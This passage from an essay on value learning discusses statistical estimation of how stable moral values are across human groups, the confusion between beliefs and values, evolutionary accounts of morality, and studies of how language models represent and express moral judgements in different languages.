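Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest a level of this kind. For example, every group might value relatives highly, while groups might differ widely in how much they value their own members. But they did not estimate how values are distributed across groups, and neither did Kim and colleagues, who illustrated their method by fitting it to 99 people from Denmark.

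If researchers did know *t*, it would tell a machine how much to rely on what it already knew when it met a new group. Suppose the machine observes *n* people from that group. Its best estimate of the group's average weight is

(*n*/*s*² × sample average + 1/*t*² × human average) ÷ (*n*/*s*² + 1/*t*²).

Suppose the human average is 0.4, *s* is 0.1, and the 25 people the machine observes have an average of 0.5. If *t* is 0.02, the estimate is 0.45, halfway between the two averages. If *t* is 0.2, the estimate is 0.499, because the machine relies almost entirely on the people it observed. If *t* were zero, the estimate would stay at 0.4 however many people the machine observed. A designer can therefore choose a point on the scale between building a value in and learning it.

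Researchers need many groups to estimate *t*. Even if they chose groups at random and measured each average perfectly, a 95 per cent confidence interval based on ten groups would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed spread. With two groups, as in the cooking game, it would run from about 0.4 to 32 times the observed spread. Two groups can show that a weight varies, but they provide almost no information about how stable it is across humanity.

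### The identification problem

Another difficulty is that people act on their beliefs as well as their values, and a larger sample would not remove it. The woman who walks past the first bakery may prefer the bread at the second, or she may wrongly believe the first is closed. Researchers call this an identification problem, because different combinations of values and beliefs produce the same behaviour.

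Suppose Ana gives up 3 points so that her partner gains 8. If she gives her own points a weight of 1 and her partner's a weight of *w*, this is worthwhile when 8*w* is greater than 3, or *w* is greater than 0.375. An observer might conclude that her *w* is 0.4. But Bea, whose *w* is only 0.2, would do the same if she believed her partner would gain 16.

| | Ana | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on her partner | 0.4 | 0.2 |
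| Gain she expects for her partner | 8 | 16 |
| Value of that gain to her | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Her choice when giving costs 3 | Gives | Gives |
| Value to her if she learns the gain is only 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Her choice then | Gives | Keeps her points |

The difference matters when the facts change. A machine that assumed Bea's weight was 0.4 would predict that she would keep giving after she learned the truth.

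Observing the same choice repeatedly does not help to tell Ana and Bea apart. These models usually assume that people choose somewhat randomly but more often pick the options they prefer more strongly. Under Kim and colleagues' formula, both women would give about 55 per cent of the time. Changing the cost would only show that both become indifferent at 3.2 points. Changing the gain might not separate them either. If Bea always believed her partner would receive twice the stated amount, both women would value a stated gain of 4 points at 1.6.

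Kim and colleagues also found that Americans took longer over dilemmas that their model rated as close, and they suggest using response times to learn values faster. Response times could show how strongly someone preferred one option, but Ana and Bea have equally strong preferences, so their response times would not distinguish them either.

The cooking game has the same problem. Participants who kept their onions may have cared little about the other player, but they may also have thought an onion would hardly help, or suspected they were playing against a computer. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they measured behaviour and did not ask about beliefs or intentions towards the other player. The values of 0.27 and 0.08 could therefore partly reflect different beliefs about the game.

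A hierarchical model does not solve this problem on its own. It could infer that Bea's weight was 0.4 because most people in her group seemed to have that weight, but if they all shared her mistake, the estimate for the whole group would be wrong. A difference in beliefs between groups could then look like a difference in values, as in the old dispute over whether moral disagreements are really factual. Different beliefs could also hide a real difference in values, making a weight that varies between groups look the same in all of them.

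Other kinds of evidence can help. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) describes models that infer people's beliefs and desires together from their actions and emotional expressions. If Bea looked disappointed when her partner received only 8 points, an observer could infer that she had expected more. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that a machine could ask about ambiguous cases. The simplest approach would be to ask people, before they choose, what they expect to happen, or to show them the result and see whether they choose differently next time.

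Even with accurate information about people's beliefs, a machine could still infer the wrong value from their choices. Someone who helps a few members of another ethnic group may care about everyone equally, or may favour her own group but make exceptions for some friends. To tell which is true, the machine would need data on how she treats strangers from that other group.

### Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology

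The online essay *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes defining the fixed part of human values as the evolved adaptations that affect which outcomes people prefer. It offers this as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they were better informed, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

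According to the essay, evolved moral intuitions provide only a partial ordering of outcomes, meaning they rank some pairs of outcomes and leave others unranked. Almost everyone would rank human extinction below both a society that emphasises individual rights and one that emphasises group cohesion. But people disagree about which society is better, so the ordering leaves that pair unranked. An AI could prefer either society without contradicting the values people share, and could learn from each community which to prefer there.

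The fixed part can also include conditional rules. In the discussion below the essay, its author suggests that people who grow up in a society under threat might develop a stronger preference for cohesion. Allowing for such rules is an advantage over the statistical definition of stability. If groups had faced different dangers, their average weights on cohesion would differ, and a hierarchical model would treat the weight as local. Without data on the dangers, the model would miss the shared rule behind the differences.

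The disadvantage is that adaptations are much harder to identify than variation. The essay concedes that many ideas in evolutionary psychology are plausible but not yet adequately tested. For example, it says that human intuitions are clearly against incest, but that surveys differ on how many cultures have a rule against it. The proposal therefore gives a machine a programme of research to carry out, but very few established values so far.

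### Tendencies that people reject on reflection

Even if psychologists identified a universal, evolved moral tendency, people might not want a machine to act on it. For instance, people in all seven societies that Fessler and colleagues studied judged wrongs less severely when they happened far away. Many people, particularly those living far from the machine's designers, would see this as a bias to correct.

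In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine a more general challenge from evolutionary debunking arguments such as Sharon Street's. They consider these among the best arguments from empirical findings for changing our values. The essay treats an evolutionary origin as what makes something a human value, while a debunker treats the same origin as a reason to doubt that value.

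The essay does allow for reflection, which it describes as an evolved ability. It suggests that when an evolved preference has become harmful in modern conditions, as the taste for sugar and fat has, an AI should consider what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. But a tendency can benefit the people who have it and still be unjust. If favouring one's own ethnic group when hiring helped that group prosper, this tendency would not be maladaptive, yet many people would reject it on reflection.

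One reader similarly objected that values taken from evolutionary psychology would tend towards tribalism. The author replied that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. This may be a good argument for impartiality, but it depends on the consequences of tribalism today and does not show that people evolved to be impartial.

If reflection can overrule any evolved tendency, the standard is people's reflective judgements, and evolutionary psychology only describes where their reflection starts. Another reader concluded that the proposal continues Yudkowsky's rather than replacing it. People in different societies might also reach different conclusions on reflection, and then only some of what evolved would be safe to build in.

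Systems that infer values from behaviour can infer the wrong ones, because people often act in ways they do not approve of. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model separates inferring other people's values from adopting them. Its simulated children copy the values of people they care about, but also revise their principles to fit their attachments to particular individuals. A machine would need its own rule for deciding which inferred values to act on.

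Oliveira's agents act on the reward function they have learned. The researchers recognise that such a system could learn prejudice from the people it observes, and suggest filtering what it learns and does for discrimination and violations of the law. Those filters would be the fixed part of its morality, and would come from lawmakers and designers rather than from evidence about what all humans share.

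### Agreement that could have been otherwise

Every group in a sample may also share a value because of circumstances that could have been different. Ancient Athens, Rome and Carthage all accepted slavery. A hierarchical model fitted to these three societies would have given a small estimate of *t*, and a machine that relied on that estimate would have treated the acceptance of slavery as a stable human value.

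Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulations of moral change show how quickly such agreement could disappear. Two simulated groups began with strong favouritism towards relatives and their own members. In each generation, some people formed an attachment to someone else and adjusted their principles to fit it. When a quarter of the population did this with someone chosen at random, most of the weight shifted to impartial principles within three generations. When people formed attachments mainly to those they already dealt with, the shift took about ten generations. A survey of the first generation would have found favouritism in both groups and no sign that it was about to decline.

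The simulations show that a small *t* is compatible with rapid change, because *t* measures differences between groups at one time. They cannot show how fast real societies change, because the simulated values hardly moved without the assumption that people want their principles to match their attachments. A value that persisted through changes in wealth, institutions and contact with outsiders would be better evidence of stability than a small *t*.

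This objection applies less to the evolutionary definition, which requires evidence of an adaptation as well as agreement. The acceptance of slavery would not qualify merely because it was widespread. But in practice, agreement across societies is one of the main clues that something is an adaptation, so a misleading sample could mislead evolutionary psychologists too.

A machine should remain able to revise even the values that seem most stable. If designers fix the weight given to a value when that weight actually varies, no amount of observation will correct the mistake, whereas treating a stable weight as variable only means that the machine needs more observations to learn it. Designers may still have good reason to fix some rules permanently, such as a rule against causing human extinction, because breaking it even once would be irreversible. That reason would hold even if psychologists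 found a society that disagreed with the rule.

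## What language models absorb from many cultures

A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. It can make plausible judgements about lying, theft or an unfair inheritance, and because it has no evolved moral faculty, it must have learned them from what people have written and from the training that developers add afterwards. If a pattern of moral judgement appears in a model, at least one kind of learner can acquire it without being innately prepared to. Researchers can also put the same question to the same model in a dozen languages, which they can hardly ever do with a person.

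However, a language model is a poor stand-in for a child. It processes far more words than any child hears, and it lacks social experiences such as being scolded for hitting a playmate. Studying a model can show which moral patterns are present in text, but not how children acquire them.

### Looking for moral foundations inside models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for Haidt's foundations in the internal states of seven models. Six were released in 2024: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion, and Mistral 7B. The seventh, Qwen3-30B, was released in 2025. The researchers tested a base version of each model, which had only learned to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, which had been trained further to follow instructions and give answers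 that people prefer.

Each layer of a model represents a text as a list of several thousand numbers, its internal state. The researchers collected about 200 short scenarios for each of five foundations, and a similar number about breaches of social convention. They then calculated a direction for each foundation. For care, it was

direction = average state for care scenarios − average state for the comparison scenarios,

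scaled to a length of 1. Suppose a state had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for care and (1, 1) for the comparison. The difference is (2, 0), which scales to (1, 0). A new text with the state (2.5, 4) would then score 2.5 for care.

Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base versions, each of the five directions distinguished the relevant posts from comparison material. The separation was sometimes slight, and the researchers report only that a relevant post would outscore a comparison text more than 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Later training did not create the directions but did alter them, and its effects varied by model. Care became more distinct in the smaller Llama model, while all five foundations became less distinct in the smallest Qwen model.

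The researchers also changed the states while the models answered the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire:

new state = old state + strength × direction.

Adding the care direction made a model agree more with statements about care, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers changed roughly in proportion to how strongly the direction was added or subtracted. The directions therefore influence the answers rather than only correlating with them. Some foundations also had identifiable parts. In the smaller instruction-tuned Llama model, for example, care included separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress.

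### Support for the theory or an echo of its categories

Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as support for Haidt's view that morality has several foundations, and against Gray's view that it rests on perceived harm. But they found five directions partly because they supplied five labels. If they had sorted the scenarios by Curry's seven kinds of cooperation, or by setting (home, work or school), they would probably have found a direction for each of those categories too. A fairer test would compare how well rival lists with the same number of categories separated the same posts.

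The result does not refute Gray either. A model could represent flag-burning and cruelty to dogs differently because they are different subjects, yet condemn both because they seem harmful. To test this, researchers could weaken whatever internal states represent harm in the model and see whether it still condemned flag-burning.

A direction may also represent something broader than its label suggests. *Value Entanglement* (2026) examined base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B, all released in 2024 or 2025. In both versions, a text's score on a moral direction was correlated with its score for good grammar or economic value. Yu and colleagues' directions are less vulnerable to this problem because they contrast one kind of wrong with others, which should largely cancel out general badness. They could still partly reflect how serious the wrongs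 were.

The study shows that a learner without evolved modules can form categories like the foundations, so finding these categories in people's answers is weak evidence for such modules. The findings are also compatible with nativism, because the people who wrote the text may have had innately prepared minds and left the pattern in it. Some of the text was probably about the theory itself, since many web pages describe the foundations and reproduce the questionnaires. Because the scenarios and posts were in English, the study does not show whether writing from other cultures contains the same five categories.

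### Questionnaires written for people

Researchers often give models questionnaires designed for people. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo in eight languages, and found considerable variation between languages. Comparing such scores with national averages assumes that a score means the same for a model as for a person, but scores often don't mean the same thing even for people in different countries.

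Psychologists validate a questionnaire by studying how answers vary across a population of people, and it is unclear what the equivalent population would be for models. Repeated answers from one model differ mostly by chance, and different models were trained on much of the same text. Researchers can create variation by telling a model to play a character, but *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this can change the whole profile of moral scores. One character raised the models' average scores for authority and purity, another raised those for loyalty and fairness, and a third lowered most of them. A score therefore describes a model together with a particular prompt.

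Some evidence supports the questionnaires. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave several models tests of sexism, racism and moral foundations, and found that the scores were related to one another as psychological theory predicts. It also includes reworded versions of the statements, which help to show whether a model is reacting only to familiar phrases. Still, a model that had learned from descriptions of the theory might reproduce the expected relationships without applying the moral concerns being tested to actual cases.

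A questionnaire is more useful if it predicts what respondents will do or how they will judge particular acts. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' answers about abstract principles did not match their judgements of concrete cases. Researchers can reasonably use questionnaires to compare a model before and after a change, as in the experiments on internal states, but not yet to conclude that a model cares about purity as much as the average Iranian does.

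### The same dilemmas in different languages

Concrete cases avoid some of these problems. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked models whether acts were permissible, and later revised the study to include models from 2026. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) asked models who was in the wrong in everyday conflicts. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked them for the morals of stories, and in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked them about acts such as bribery and tax evasion.

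| Task | Languages | Models, with year of release |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether acts are permissible | Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish | Mistral 7B (2023); Llama 3.1 8B, 3.2 3B and 3.3 70B (2024); OLMo 2 32B (2025); four sizes each of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 (2026) |
| Deciding who is in the wrong | English, Chinese | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-OSS 20B, Grok 4, Nemotron Nano 9B, Magistral Medium, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Ernie 4.5 21B, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-235B; in less detail, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini, Kimi K2, Llama 4 Maverick (all 2025) |
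| Writing the moral of a story | 14, including Arabic, Hebrew, Japanese and Korean | GPT-4o, Phi-3 3.8B, Aya 8B and 35B (2024); Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 8B (2025) |
| Rating bribery, tax evasion and similar acts | Danish, Japanese, English, Chinese, Swahili, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian, Bengali | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 (2024); Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 (2025) |

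These results may not hold for later models, since developers change both the text and the training.

Farid's group found that models usually matched human judgements best in English. For one set of questions, the group compared the models' answers in each language with answers from speakers of that language. On F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

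The models may have scored low in Hindi because they had trouble with the task, so the scores do not show that they have a different morality in that language. If each question had two possible answers, tossing a coin would score about 0.5. Always giving the same answer would score about 0.33 if half the correct answers were yes.

The models' explanations differed less than their verdicts. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B classify the ethical theories used in the explanations from Qwen3.5 27B, the most accurate model. Reasoning about consequences was the most common kind in five languages, while reasoning about duty was the most common in Hindi. An expert who checked 40 explanations in English and Hindi mostly agreed with the classification, but nobody checked the other four languages in this way.

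### The language of the story and the language of the reasoning

When a model gives different verdicts in English and Chinese, it may be responding differently to the Chinese story, or reasoning differently in Chinese. Li and colleagues varied the language of the story and the language of reasoning separately, so that a model might read a story in English but have to reason about it in Chinese. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English but supported them in Chinese.

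The researchers used 847 conflicts from a Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Nine models could do the task in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language altered the share of narrators condemned by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for changing the story language. The figures for the Chinese stories were nearly the same. The models varied widely, however. Changing the reasoning language shifted Ernie's verdicts by more than 20 points and Claude's by less than 3.

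The reasoning language affected the overall rate of condemnation about twice as much as the story's language did. But changing either one changed a similar number of verdicts on the Reddit stories, and on the Chinese stories, changing the story's language changed more verdicts in four models. This could be because changing the story's language makes some verdicts harsher and others milder, so the shifts mostly cancel out, while changing the reasoning language moves more verdicts in the same direction. When both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese, most models were more lenient than when both were in English.

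Li and colleagues also estimated how much each moral concern contributed to the verdicts:

log odds of condemnation = baseline + sum of (weight × presence) for each concern.

The order of the weights stayed much the same across languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The main change was in the baseline. If the concerns in a story add 0.5 to the log odds, a baseline of −0.5 gives log odds of 0, which is a 50 per cent chance of condemnation. A baseline of −1 lowers that chance to about 38 per cent. The models' verdicts therefore differed between languages even though they gave the features similar weights.

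The baseline may have changed for reasons unrelated to Chinese morality. Reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning tended to come with lenient verdicts. The instruction to reason like a native speaker may also have led models to play a character. Some Chinese models rarely followed the instruction to reason in English, but among models that mostly did, the reasoning language still had the larger effect on how often they condemned.

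The reasoning language had a larger effect in Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, where models advised a nuclear power on whether to attack a defenceless opponent. When an English prompt told them to reason in Japanese, recommendations to launch fell from 93 to 37 per cent. But five of the nine models showed no effect of language, because they recommended a launch in nearly every condition.

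Wording can also produce apparent moral differences. In some languages, "yes" in reply to a negative question confirms the negative, so the same word can express opposite judgements. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) addresses this problem by using two machine translations of each story in each language, writing the questions separately in each language, and varying whether a reply had to begin with "yes", "no" or a moral verdict. A difference between languages that persists through all these variations is more likely to be moral.

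### Stories with fewer morals

Wu and Piper asked how much interpretations of the same story varied. They chose one novel from each of 14 countries and translated a summary of each novel into all 14 countries' languages. For every summary in every language, three people from the corresponding country each wrote a moral, 588 in all. Seven models did the same task, with instructions to answer like a native speaker from that country.

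Software then measured how similar the morals were in meaning. Most models' morals were more alike across languages than the human ones. For one story, GPT-4o mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages. Morals from two of the smaller models varied more than the human ones but resembled them less, so the variation probably reflected poor answers. People tended to prefer GPT-4o's morals to human ones. When choosing between two human morals, they slightly favoured the one from their own culture.

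Wu and Piper conclude that the models reduce cultural diversity, but their data show more clearly that the models reduce individual diversity. The average similarity between morals written by people in different languages was 0.42. Within a language it was only 0.011 higher, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. On average, then, the morals written by two Italians differed almost as much as those written by an Italian and a Korean. Each model was in effect one author writing in 14 languages, and a person who did that would probably repeat herself too. A better comparison would collect several morals from a model in each language and test whether they differed more between languages than within them.

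The researchers had also replaced about 12 per cent of the human morals because they looked AI-written. This could have made people seem more original, but the results were similar when the researchers put those morals back.

### Bribery in Danish and Bengali

Powdthavee tested whether language models judge bribery and tax evasion more leniently in the languages of more corrupt countries. Where officials are corrupt and courts unreliable, people may come to regard such acts as a reasonable way to get by. If their writing reflects this, a model should be more lenient in Bengali than in Danish, because corruption is much worse in Bangladesh than in Denmark.

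In the first of two studies, six models rated acts that depend on institutions, such as making an informal payment to an official for a permit, and personal dilemmas that do not, such as deceiving a friend. The predicted divergence did not appear. Across 48,128 ratings on a five-point scale, the average spread between languages was 0.19 points for the institutional cases and 0.20 for the personal ones. Language explained less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in ratings.

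Powdthavee suspected that explicit mentions of bribery or corruption triggered a standard response that the models had learned in later training. In the second study, he therefore added ambiguous versions that did not state that the institutions had failed. Ratings differed more between languages for these than for the explicit versions, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086) in this comparison, which was the main test he had specified in advance. Ratings of the ambiguous cases varied significantly more between languages than ratings of the personal dilemmas. This could reflect differences in institutions, but a model may also fill in the details of a vague story differently in each language.

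The theory also predicts that languages from countries with very different institutions will produce the most different ratings. The correlation was weak and not significant (0.16). It rose to 0.52 and became significant when Powdthavee left out Chinese, but he decided to do so only after seeing the results. He suggests reasons why Chinese might be unusual, such as political censorship of one model, and describes the finding as a hypothesis for another study to test. The idea that later training suppresses differences also needs a direct test, because he did not examine any base models.

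### Three explanations of agreement

Several of these studies found more agreement across languages than a simple view of culture would predict. There are at least three possible explanations.

**Shared human judgement.** People who write in different languages may make similar moral judgements, and models may learn them separately from each language.

Most models learn from far more English than any other language, and may apply judgements learned from English when they answer in Hindi. Farid's group traced more than 26,000 responses to training text and found that about 3 per cent of the wording was copied. This shows that the models were not simply reciting, but it can't rule out English influence, because a Hindi answer based on an English text would share almost no wording with it.

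A model may give the same kinds of answer in every language because its developers trained it to. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that when researchers used extra training to instil compassion for animals in a model with 8 billion parameters, the compassion carried over to other languages. A model can therefore express a value in a language whose speakers may not share it. The effects of later training differ between models. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that it made a Llama model, and to a lesser extent a Qwen model, more willing to put personal preferences before cultural norms, while DeepSeek and Mistral models became less willing. These differences are consistent with the explanation, which only requires training to have uniform effects across the languages of a single model.

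To separate the explanations, researchers could train otherwise identical models on text from one language each and compare them with a model trained on all the languages together. They would test the multilingual model before and after its later training.

| Explanation | Separate base models, one per language | Mixed base model | Mixed model after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared human judgement | Agree | Agrees across languages | Agrees across languages |
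| Dominance of English | Disagree | Agrees, and resembles English speakers | Agrees, and resembles English speakers |
| Uniform later training | Disagree | Disagrees across languages | Agrees across languages |

The explanations can also be combined, so the useful measure would be the increase in agreement from one column to the next. Researchers would need to remove translations from the separate collections, or English judgements would get into all of them. They would also need judgements from speakers of each language, because models could agree with one another while misrepresenting all of those speakers. Base models are bad at using rating scales, so it would be better to compare the probabilities they assign to different continuations of a story.

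None of these studies made the full comparison. The last two columns would be the easiest to test, because developers have already released many models in both versions. Yu and colleagues used such pairs to show that moral categories exist before later training, but they tested only in English.

Even if the separate models agreed, this would not show that the judgements were innate, just as agreement between societies would not. Agreement between models would also cover only societies that produce a lot of text. The Hadza and the Yasawans, who gave intention unusually little weight in several of the accident stories, have written very little for a model to learn from.
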